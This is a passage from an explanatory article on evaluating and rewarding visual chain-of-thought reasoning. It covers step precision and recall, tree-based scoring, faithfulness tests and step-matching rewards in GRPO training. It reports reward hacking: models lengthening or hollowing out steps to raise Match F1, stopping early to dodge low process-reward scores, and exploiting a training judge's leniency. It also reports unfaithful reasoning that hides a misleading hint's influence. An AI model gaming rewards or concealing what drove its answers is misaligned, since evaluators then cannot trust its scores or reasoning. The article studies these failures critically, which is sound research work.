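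- Chain C misreads 8 m as 6 m and makes no other mistake. It gives the garden as 6 m by 5 m and the pond as 2 m by 2 m, calculates areas of 30 m² and 4 m², and arrives at 26 m² of grass for €78.

Under MME-CoT's rules, the scores are:

| Chain | Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | Right | 15/16 = 0.94 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.97 |
| C | Wrong | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.33 |

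Chains A and C have the same recall for different reasons. Chain A leaves out four steps, while chain C includes a version of all six but gets four of the values wrong. The padding in chain B barely lowers its score, and wouldn't have lowered it if the bench had been the right colour.

Chain A's perfect precision isn't informative either, since a chain that only remarked that the garden has a pond would also score 1.00.

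### Why a reference step may be missing

Chain A could lack the two areas because the model guessed the answer, calculated them without writing them down, or used another method. With the pond in a corner, the grass can be split into a 6 m by 5 m rectangle and a 2 m by 3 m one, which gives 30 + 6 = 36 without using either area on the list. A chain showing this method in full would have a recall of only 4/6.

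A person reading the chain can easily recognise a full derivation by another method. It is harder to tell a guess from a calculation the model didn't write down, but changing the question helps. If the pond becomes 3 m wide and the model answers €93, it is almost certainly doing the calculation.

Models can often answer correctly without writing out steps. In MME-CoT, GPT-4o answered 35.5% of the reasoning questions correctly when the prompt asked for the answer alone, compared with 40.6% when it asked for steps. Some of the correct answers given without steps will be lucky guesses, since about half of the questions are multiple choice, but probably not most of them.

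Jiang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from low recall. They compare GPT-4o with QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B, another open model that writes long chains:

| Model | Right answers (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| QVQ-72B | 41.0 | 50.5 |
| Virgo-72B | 41.8 | 49.2 |

QVQ and Virgo gave slightly more correct answers but covered slightly fewer reference steps. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that long chains sometimes skip steps and still reach a correct answer, which goes against the principle of stepwise reasoning.

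The accuracy gaps are too small to support firm conclusions. On 837 questions, QVQ's lead is about three questions and Virgo's about ten. Virgo's lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if Virgo and GPT-4o differed in correctness on at most about 26 questions, for example if Virgo alone was right on 18 and GPT-4o alone on 8. Two models this different probably disagree on far more.

For recall, the test depends on how much the difference between two models' scores varies from question to question. QVQ's deficit of 0.7 points would pass only if the standard deviation of that difference were below about 10 points. This is implausible because a single reference step is worth about 22 points on an average question. For Virgo's deficit of 2.0 points, the limit is about 30, so that deficit could be real.

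Even if the gaps are real, they don't show that steps are missing from solutions that reach the right answer. Suppose GPT-4o and QVQ both cover 90% of the reference steps when their answer is right. The published averages then imply that they cover 24.7% and 23.1% when it is wrong. The whole difference in recall would then come from solutions that reach a wrong answer.

A direct test would compare recall only on questions that both models answered correctly, then have a person check whether each missing step was necessary. It should also use references that GPT-4o didn't help to draft.

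### One misreading, several wrong steps

Chain C contains one mistake, but four of its six steps are wrong. A chain that read the plan correctly but multiplied by €2 at the end would also contain one mistake, but its precision would be 5/6. A plain average of right and wrong steps therefore penalises an early mistake much more than a late one. It also gives chain C the same score as a six-step chain with four unrelated errors.

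A judge could instead accept any step that follows from the ones before it. Chain C would then get 5/6, the same as the chain with the late mistake. This scores the arithmetic more fairly, but it gives a high score to a solution whose answer is €30 off.

This problem is especially common in visual reasoning because later steps depend so heavily on the first few readings of the image. For this reason, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate perception steps from reasoning steps in *Journey Before Destination*. Only perception steps can be checked against the image, but an error in one of them can spread through the rest of the chain.

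*RPTS* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) handles dependent steps by turning the chain into a tree. The leaves are the pieces of evidence from the image and the text, and every other node is a conclusion drawn from the nodes below it. GPT-4 rewrites the chain as a series of premises and conclusions, then scores each conclusion from 0 to 1, given only its premises. If the score is below 0.5, GPT-4 rescores the conclusion with all the textual evidence and earlier conclusions as premises, and RPTS multiplies the new score by 0.8. The step's final score is the higher of the original and the reduced score.

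Conclusions drawn directly from the image are scored differently, by how similar they are to an annotated correct reading. The total is a weighted average:

$$w_i = \lambda^{|h_f - h_i|}, \qquad \text{RPTS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here s_i is the score of step i, and h_i is its height, the number of links on the longest path down to a piece of evidence. The weight is largest at height h_f and shrinks by a factor of λ with each level away from it. Wang and Zhang use h_f = 1 and λ = 0.9, which puts slightly more weight on the first conclusions. For chain C, with ideal scoring, this gives:

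| Step | Height | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garden is 6 m by 5 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The pond is 2 m by 2 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The garden's area is 30 m² | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The pond's area is 4 m² | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The grass covers 26 m² | 3 | 0.81 | 1 |
| The grass costs €78 | 4 | 0.729 | 1 |

The result is 4.339/5.339 = 0.81, close to the unweighted 0.83. If the single mistake were in the last step instead, the score would be 0.86. At these settings, it is hard to tell from the total that the answer is wrong.

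The tree is more useful for finding the mistake. With λ = 0, only the steps at height h_f count, so an evaluator can calculate a separate score for each height. Chain C gets 0.5 at height 1 and 1 at heights 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that the mistake was in reading the plan. This works only if the similarity measure detects the wrong number, which it may miss because "6 m by 5 m" is very similar to "8 m by 5 m".

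Wang and Zhang tested the method on 390 problems in which a model has to agree or disagree with a statement, using evidence from both images and text. They then discarded right answers whose reasoning scored below 0.5. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Accuracy | Average RPTS | Accuracy after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
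| InternVL2-76B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llava-Next-7B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Llava-Next-7B lost almost half of its right answers, and Llama-3.2-90B fell behind InternVL2-76B. Such losses are unsurprising when a question has only two possible answers, because a model with no usable reasoning can still be right half the time.

The number of discarded answers depends on the weights, so it should always be reported with its settings. For InternVL2-26B, right answers with low-scoring reasoning made up 10.3% of all problems when every step had equal weight, and 18.2% with λ = 0.2 and h_f = 1.

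Every model except GPT-4o scored poorly at height 1. Conclusions from images also scored lower than conclusions from text. InternVL2-76B, for example, scored 0.60 on conclusions from images and 0.92 on those from text. Wang and Zhang attribute this to weak image processing. They are probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two kinds of conclusion are scored by different methods.

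RPTS shares a weakness with precision because its formula has no term for missing steps. Wang and Zhang suggest that some open models kept fairly high scores by repeating sound statements that never led to the required conclusion.

A tree is also limited because each node supports only one conclusion. In the garden problem, the pond's width could be used for both its area and the distance from the pond to the far wall. For long text-only chains, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use a graph in which a step can draw on several earlier steps and support several later ones. They also judge efficiency separately from soundness, so padding like chain B's would count against a chain.

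### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

All of these scores measure whether the written steps are right. They don't measure whether the steps reflect how the model arrived at its answer, which is usually called faithfulness. Chain C could be completely faithful if the model misread the plan and wrote its steps from that misreading. Chain B could be unfaithful if the model recognised the puzzle, remembered the answer and then wrote a suitable solution.

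The word "faithfulness" causes confusion because researchers use it in several ways. Jiang and colleagues say precision measures faithfulness, by which they mean the accuracy of the steps. Uppaal and colleagues mean agreement with the image. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) mean agreement between the chain and the final answer, which they note is weaker than reflecting the model's actual decision process.

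No one can read that process directly from the text, so researchers change something and observe whether the chain and the answer change with it. Suppose someone edits the diagram in the triangle problem so that EF is 4 instead of 3. The correct length of DE is then 12 instead of 9, and there are four main outcomes:

| EF in the chain | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Both the chain and the answer follow the image |
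| 3 | 9 | The model missed the change |
| 4 | 9 | The answer doesn't come from the stated reading |
| 3 | 12 | The answer comes from a reading that the chain doesn't report |

The last two outcomes are evidence that the chain is unfaithful. The first suggests a faithful chain but doesn't prove it, since the chain and the answer could each depend on the image independently.

#### Editing the image

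Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, removed one object from each of several thousand images. For eight open models, they measured how much the removal changed the probabilities of the possible answers and whether each model's text mentioned the object. Faithful text should mention an object more often when removing it changes those probabilities more.

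The correlation was weak. For reasoning written before the answer, it averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it averaged 0.30 and 0.26, and it was higher than for the earlier reasoning for every model on both datasets.

Part of this difference may be noise. When Menzat and colleagues ran 500 images through the same editor without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B's probabilities still changed. This change was 57% as large as the change after a real removal when the model reasoned first, and 36% as large when it answered first. More random change would weaken the correlation even if the reasoning were equally faithful.

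These results suggest that even a true statement about an object is poor evidence that the object affected the answer.

#### Adding a misleading hint

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, gave models hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One test used 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly without hints. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times, and its reasoning didn't mention the marks in 40 of them. In one example, it described a purple polygon as red, as if reporting what it saw.

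The model can read the polygon's colour, but the hint changed its answer. A key-step judge would correctly reject the step "the polygon is red", but an evaluator would probably record the error as a misreading of the image. An evaluator can therefore use step scores to find an error and still mistake its cause.

When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint pointing to the same wrong colour as the marks, the model followed the hints 49 times and mentioned neither in only 6 of those cases. Its reasoning disclosed the hints more often, but its answers got worse. In 35 of the 49 cases, it mentioned the written hint but not the marks, so a chain can disclose one influence and omit another.

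Recent closed models do this too, although the samples are small. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the hints in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On 48 questions about recoloured photographs, it never followed the hints. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time.

A reader who doesn't know about a hint may find its influence hard to detect. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) put maths problems entirely inside images, so that the only relevant text in the prompt was a false hint. A second model read the reasoning. When the reasoning came from models trained to reason at length, the second model could often detect the hint's influence if told to look for a hint. It did worse when it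 had to decide whether the answer came from the image or the text, because the long, fluent chains made the hint look like part of a visual argument. A key-step judge isn't told to look for hints either.

#### Changing the steps

Other experiments interfere with the chain itself. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning. They either replaced the enlarged crops with crops of the wrong area or inserted mistakes into the written steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench, a test about small details in large images:

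| Model | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops. This conclusion may be too strong, because they replaced the crops but left the text unchanged. If a model had already described the correct crop in the text, it no longer needed the crop to answer.

The larger effect of the text is also hard to interpret, because a chain usually contains its own answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with 50 photographs and misleading hints. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 3 right when it continued from reasoning it had written influenced by the hints, and 30 when it continued from reasoning it had written without them. It got 38 right when given only the answer from the reasoning written without hints, and 1 when given that reasoning without the answer. The answer alone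 could therefore explain the whole improvement. The shortened reasoning was mostly generic, so more specific steps might still have helped.

Zhao and colleagues started the reasoning of five open models with a false argument. Some models still gave the right answer, but often after a chain that supported the wrong one. The models whose accuracy held up best also had chains and answers that disagreed most. In MME-CoT, such a response could get credit for the final answer but lose points on precision for the earlier steps, even though those steps may have had little effect on the answer.

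The same five models often answered spatial questions about as accurately without their reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty remark, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by more than 5 points in the other two.

Written steps matter more on harder problems, at least for some models. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut chains off at different points and had the model answer from what remained. On MathVerse, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate when given more of the chain, while ordinary models changed little. On ScienceQA, which has easier school science questions, most models did nearly as well with very little of the chain. Across 18 models, the final answer was often already the one the model rated most likely before the chain began or within its first few steps.

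A step score is therefore more likely to reflect the reasoning that produced an answer when the problem is hard and the model was trained to reason. For simple questions about what a picture shows, the chain may mostly justify an answer the model was already likely to give.

### When the reasoning is only a summary

Some providers, including OpenAI, hide their models' raw reasoning and show users a summary, so an evaluator can score only the summary or the explanation in the final response. This also affects comparisons of faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that the reasoning of closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their answers much more often than the reasoning of open models did. For o3, the evidence covers only the text that OpenAI makes available.

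A summary can lower recall while raising precision. Suppose a model works through the garden problem in 20 scored steps, including all six reference steps and four false starts that it later corrects. Its precision is 16/20 = 0.80 and its recall is 1.00. If the summary gives only the area of the grass and its cost, precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.33. F1 drops from 0.89 to 0.50, although the reasoning hasn't changed.

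Two models' scores may differ because one company's summaries of the reasoning are shorter. Evaluators should record whether they scored raw reasoning, a summary or an explanation in the response, and compare models only on the same kind of text. To make the comparison fair, they could require every model to write a full solution in its response. All models would then at least have the same instructions, even if the solution differs from the hidden reasoning.

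## Using step matching as a training reward

Step scores can also serve as rewards in training, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program gives each answer a reward R, and GRPO compares that reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here R̄ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation, and A is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving too far from the original model keep the changes gradual.

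The simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model tries the triangle problem eight times and gets the right answer, DE = 9, twice. The two right answers each get an advantage of 1.73, and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. A chain that sets up the proportion correctly but gets the last division wrong receives the same −0.58 as one that is nonsense from the first line. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

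Rewarding only the answer also reinforces right answers with bad reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way and had a judge model check whether each chain supported its final answer. The share of unsupported answers rose from 6% at training iteration 60 to 19% at iteration 140. In one example, the reasoning arrived at −11 but the model answered 10, which was right and would have earned the full reward.

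### Three ways to reward matched steps

R1-VL, a reasoning model from 2025, uses a variant called StepGRPO that rewards step recall, the share of pre-extracted key steps found in the chain. On its own, step recall gives every key step the same weight and doesn't penalise false steps between them.

Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, object to the equal weights. Their method, published in July 2026, looks for the steps that most affect whether the model gets the answer right. They give the model the first i steps of an annotated solution, have it finish the solution 16 times, and record the share of right answers, p_i. The score of step i is

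$$K_i = p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_{i-1}} + (1 - p_i) \ln \frac{1 - p_i}{1 - p_{i-1}}$$

A step that raises the share of right answers from 0.25 to 0.75 scores 0.55, while one that raises it from 0.75 to 0.81 scores about 0.01. Deng and colleagues keep the highest-scoring third of the steps, or one step in short solutions. They repeat the selection during training because a step the model has learned no longer changes its results.

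The score doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so a step that lowers the share from 0.75 to 0.25 also scores 0.55. Deng and colleagues assume that a correct step never makes the model less accurate. But with only 16 attempts, the share can fall by chance.

During training, the model continues a solution from just before a selected step. The reward gives a weight of 2 to the final answer and 1 each to the correctness of the steps, the step format and the answer format. To check the steps, Deng and colleagues use the language model Qwen3-Max to extract keywords from the reference, and a program searches for them in the model's numbered steps. This check takes little compute and is repeatable, but a plain keyword search could accept "DE is not 9" as a match for "9". A model could also list many values until one matched, so the matcher suppresses such lists and limits the number of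 steps.

Deng and colleagues report that the step reward raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points on five benchmarks. But their scores for training without this reward are identical to those for plain GRPO without any selection of steps. If both sets of scores come from the same run, the gain comes from the whole method, not the step reward alone. They also conclude that rewarding all steps is ineffective, because R1-VL scored 63.2 on the MathVista benchmark and their model scored 69.8. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in more than their step rewards.

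Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, train Qwen3-VL-8B to write short reasoning traces, with arrows in place of full sentences. GPT-5.1 writes the reference solutions and checks them. A text-only judge, Qwen3-235B, then compares each trace with its reference and counts three things, from which the reward program calculates:

- c, the share of reference steps that the trace matches
- h, the share of those matches that rest on unsupported claims
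- u, the number of useful steps divided by the number of reference steps, up to a maximum of 1.

The main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{main}} = (1 - 0.5h) \times \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.8c & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A bonus of 0.3 × c × u rewards coverage. On problems with long reference solutions, valid extra steps, such as checking a result, can add up to 0.12 more. A correct format adds 0.1, and an invalid one subtracts 1.

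Suppose the reference has ten steps and the trace contains no unsupported claims or extra checks. Without the format reward, a right answer with no matched steps earns 0.90, while a wrong answer with nine matched and useful steps earns 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96. This gives proper credit to a solution that fails at the end, but a right answer reached by a valid method that isn't in the reference can earn less than the wrong answer.

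Xu and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 64.5 | 160 |
| Format, answer and partial credit for steps | 66.1 | 170 |
| All of these and the bonus | 67.2 | 207 |

These gains are better evidence than a higher step score would be, because the benchmarks check only the final answer. But they are small and depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to 63.5%, lower than with no step reward. Judges with 14 billion or more parameters gave 66.2% to 67.2%.

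### CRYSTAL's Causal Process Reward

Barrios and Jin use Match F1, CRYSTAL's sentence-similarity score, as part of a reward they call the Causal Process Reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.65 + 0.35 \times F1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.35 \times F1 \times 0.3 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The table compares it with a plain sum that uses the same weights:

| Response | Causal Process Reward | Plain sum |
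|---|---|---|
| Right answer, F1 = 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Right answer, F1 = 0.6 | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Wrong answer, F1 = 0.6 | 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.063 | 0.21 |

The reward, which Barrios and Jin describe as multiplicative, differs from the plain sum only when the answer is wrong. A lucky guess with no matching steps gets 0.65 under either reward, ten times as much as the wrong answer in the table. This weakens their argument that the multiplicative reward stops a model from doing well by guessing.

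The factor of 0.3 also has less effect than it seems to. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the advantages. If a group consists of two wrong answers with F1 scores of 0.2 and 0.8, their advantages are −1 and +1 with or without the factor. When all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, which ones training reinforces depends only on F1. In a mixed group, every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, because right answers get at least 0.65 and wrong ones at most 0.105.

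The published training settings also list separate weights of 2 each for format, accuracy and reasoning. If these were added to the formula above, the answer counted for more than it would under the 0.65 and 0.35 weights alone.

Barrios and Jin tested six pairs of weights on 4,546 held-out examples from the training data. Raising the step weight from 0.35 to 0.80 lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 74.8%, while F1, CRYSTAL's own measure of the steps, stayed at about 0.72 to 0.74.

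The training data consists of 30,312 questions from ScienceQA and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The four models that drafted CRYSTAL's reference steps also wrote the reference steps for these questions, but Barrios and Jin skipped the automated and human checks. They argue that the reward filters out bad references because poorly aligned steps get a low F1. This is doubtful because GRPO compares answers only within a group, and the chain most similar to a faulty reference list still gets the highest F1 in its group.

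### Results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in two phases, a schedule that Barrios and Jin call CPR-Curriculum. The first phase rewarded only the format and the answer. The second introduced the Causal Process Reward, starting with questions that have few reference steps. The table compares it with three other training runs on the CRYSTAL test:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Match F1 | Precision | Recall | Order ratio |
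|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.85 | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 | 0.723 |
| Answer only | 44.30 | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 | 0.700 |
| Additive reward | 44.92 | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 | 0.743 |
| Causal Process Reward | 41.40 | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 | 0.631 |
| CPR-Curriculum | 47.52 | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 | 0.626 |

With CPR-Curriculum, the average chain also grew from 3.73 to 5.10 steps.

Training with the additive reward lowered Match F1, even though the reward included it. The model wrote a few safe steps, with very high precision and low recall. Its accuracy collapsed at iteration 600, and Barrios and Jin stopped the run at iteration 1,500 because the gradients were no longer valid numbers. They conclude that the answer term dominated the reward and the model ignored the steps.

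That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The additive reward rescaled F1 using the average and spread of each batch, which the Causal Process Reward doesn't do. The answer-only run also broke down at iteration 1,500, so adding the terms can't be the only reason for the instability. The Causal Process Reward runs lasted 2,800 iterations. The plain sum from the earlier table would be a fairer test because it differs from the Causal Process Reward only in how it treats wrong answers.

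### What the higher F1 shows

Barrios and Jin describe the rise in Match F1 from 0.480 to 0.633 as a genuine improvement in reasoning. But they used the same measure for the reward and the test, and the same four models wrote both sets of references. The result shows that the model learned to write steps that the encoder matches to this kind of list. It doesn't show that the steps are more often true, since the encoder can match a step with a wrong number. (One passage in the supplement calls the training reward "word-overlap", which contradicts the statement that training and testing calculate F1 identically.)

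Longer chains explain most of the rise in F1. Judging from the average lengths, if precision had stayed at 0.898 while the average chain grew from 3.73 to 5.10 steps, F1 would have risen by about 0.11, nearly three quarters of the published gain of 0.153. The fall in the order ratio also comes largely from length. If the steps had been in random order, the ratio would have dropped by about 0.08 as the number of matches grew, compared with the actual drop of 0.097.

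Accuracy, a more independent test, rose by 7.67 points. Without the first phase, the Causal Process Reward produced the same F1 but raised accuracy by only 1.55 points, less than answer-only training did. Better step scores alone therefore didn't produce better answers. The two-phase schedule beat answer-only training by 3.22 points, though it also trained for longer.

Some of the accuracy gain may come from learning the expected answer format or from practice on similar questions. On the question about the smallest planet, for example, the untrained model reasoned correctly but answered "A" instead of "true". ScienceQA supplied about a fifth of the training questions and nearly a third of the test questions. Accuracy on each of CRYSTAL's five sources would show whether the model also improved on unfamiliar kinds of question.

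Barrios and Jin repeated the experiment with InternVL3.5-4B. Its accuracy rose from 37.61% to 45.76% and its Match F1 from 0.432 to 0.833, while its chains grew from 3.75 to 9.49 steps. This F1 is higher than that of all 20 models in the main CRYSTAL comparison, including GPT-5-mini at 0.773, yet nine of those models are more accurate. Match F1 is no longer a fair way to compare a model with others once the model has been trained to optimise it directly.

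The longer chains sometimes help. On one question about shapes, the original InternVL model wrote five steps and chose a wrong option without checking all three conditions. After training, it wrote 17 steps, checked the options against the conditions and chose the right option.

### When process rewards did worse than plain GRPO

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* tested step rewards from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step without a reference solution. One version added the average step score to the reward for the answer, and another gave each step its own reward. Models trained with either version ended with lower accuracy than plain GRPO on 500 test questions, and their responses became shorter.

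The proposed explanation is that the model quickly learned to produce steps that the scorer rated highly, and that correct-looking steps don't always lead to the right answer. The scorer had also learned in training to give later steps low scores, because in solutions with a wrong answer, steps after the first error rarely made progress toward the right one. A model can avoid those low scores by stopping early.

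Jia and colleagues found something similar with another process reward model. Accuracy was 49.0% before training, 49.1% after training with the average step score as an extra reward, and 53.6% after training with the answer-only reward.

Reference matching should avoid part of this problem. An average step score works like precision and can reward short, safe chains, which recall and F1 penalise. CRYSTAL's reward is instead biased towards longer chains, until they approach the length of the reference list.

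Like a process reward model, a reference matcher is an imperfect measure that the model being trained can exploit. Without the first phase of training, the Causal Process Reward gave lower accuracy than the answer-only reward, much as the process reward models did. DRT's step credit raised accuracy, but only with a capable judge. The evidence so far suggests that reference matching can help, depending on the details of the reward.

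Another option is to use step scores only to compare right answers. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* switched to a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, reduced to 0.5 if the score dropped by at least 30% from one step to the next. For example, a right answer with step scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50 would get 0.5, because the last drop is 41%. Average performance on six benchmarks improved by 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO.

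Jia and colleagues had a judge rank the right answers in each group by the quality of their reasoning. If four answers are right, the best gets up to 0.5 added to its reward of 1 and the worst loses up to 0.5. This raised accuracy to 55.9%. The share of responses with a right answer and a chain that supports it rose from 47.4% under answer-only training to 54.7%. Neither method rewards a partly right chain with a wrong answer, so the model still learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

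### Higher rewards without better reasoning

Writing more steps is the easiest way to raise a reward based on Match F1, and splitting existing steps more finely can have the same effect. Barrios and Jin try to prevent this by penalising chains that are unusually long compared with a running median. The penalty catches sudden increases in length but can miss gradual growth across all chains, because the median rises too. InternVL's chains became two and a half times as long despite the penalty.

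A model can also name the right operations without carrying them out. One question asks for the area of a rectangle that contains a circle. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote ten steps with explicit values and correctly answered 200. After training, it wrote six steps without calculations, such as "identify radius" and "determine width", and answered 100. The published F1 scores, 0.870 before training and 0.632 after, are consistent with a reference list of 13 steps and a match for every step the model wrote. The six steps without numbers therefore seem to have received the same credit per step as the ten with numbers.

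InternVL made a similar mistake on a puzzle about swapping objects. After training, it covered all 12 reference steps but counted four swaps instead of three. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their reward can't check the numbers within a step and suggest using tools for this.

When the reward comes from a judge model, training can exploit that judge's particular leniencies. Xu and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rescore responses to 1,000 training questions at three points in training:

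| Judge | Average reward at the start | After 100 iterations | After 200 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, used in training | 0.602 | 0.849 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.600 | 0.804 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.618 | 0.825 | 0.891 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the judges agree closely, with correlations of about 0.94. But the gain was 0.318 with the training judge and about 0.27 with each of the other two, so roughly a seventh of the improvement disappears with a different judge. The true gain could be smaller still, because all three judges used the same instructions and references. The published prompt also has no place for the image, so all three could miss a false visual claim.

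A stricter check would use a measure that differs from the reward in more ways than which judge it uses. For CRYSTAL, an evaluator could have people write new references, compare the numbers in each matched pair of steps, and ask the model for the same number of steps before and after training. Keeping the number of steps the same would remove most of the advantage of longer chains.

Human readers can find faults that none of the automatic measures cover. Deng and colleagues sampled 500 responses from each of four benchmarks and had ten experts review each one for right answers with clearly faulty reasoning. The rate of such cases was, on average, 2.5 to 4.7 points lower for the model trained with the step reward than for the reasoning models Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision. The experts did not review responses from the same model trained without the step reward, which would have shown the reward's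 effect more clearly.

An evaluator can test whether the new steps depend on the image by changing it. They could give the original and edited triangle diagrams to the model before and after training, and have a program check the values directly. If training raises F1 but the model updates both the length of EF and the answer no more often than before, it has probably learned to write in the style of the references without reading the diagram any better.

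An evaluator could also replace the image with an unrelated one and score the resulting chain against the original reference. If F1 barely falls, the model can get most of the reward from the question alone.
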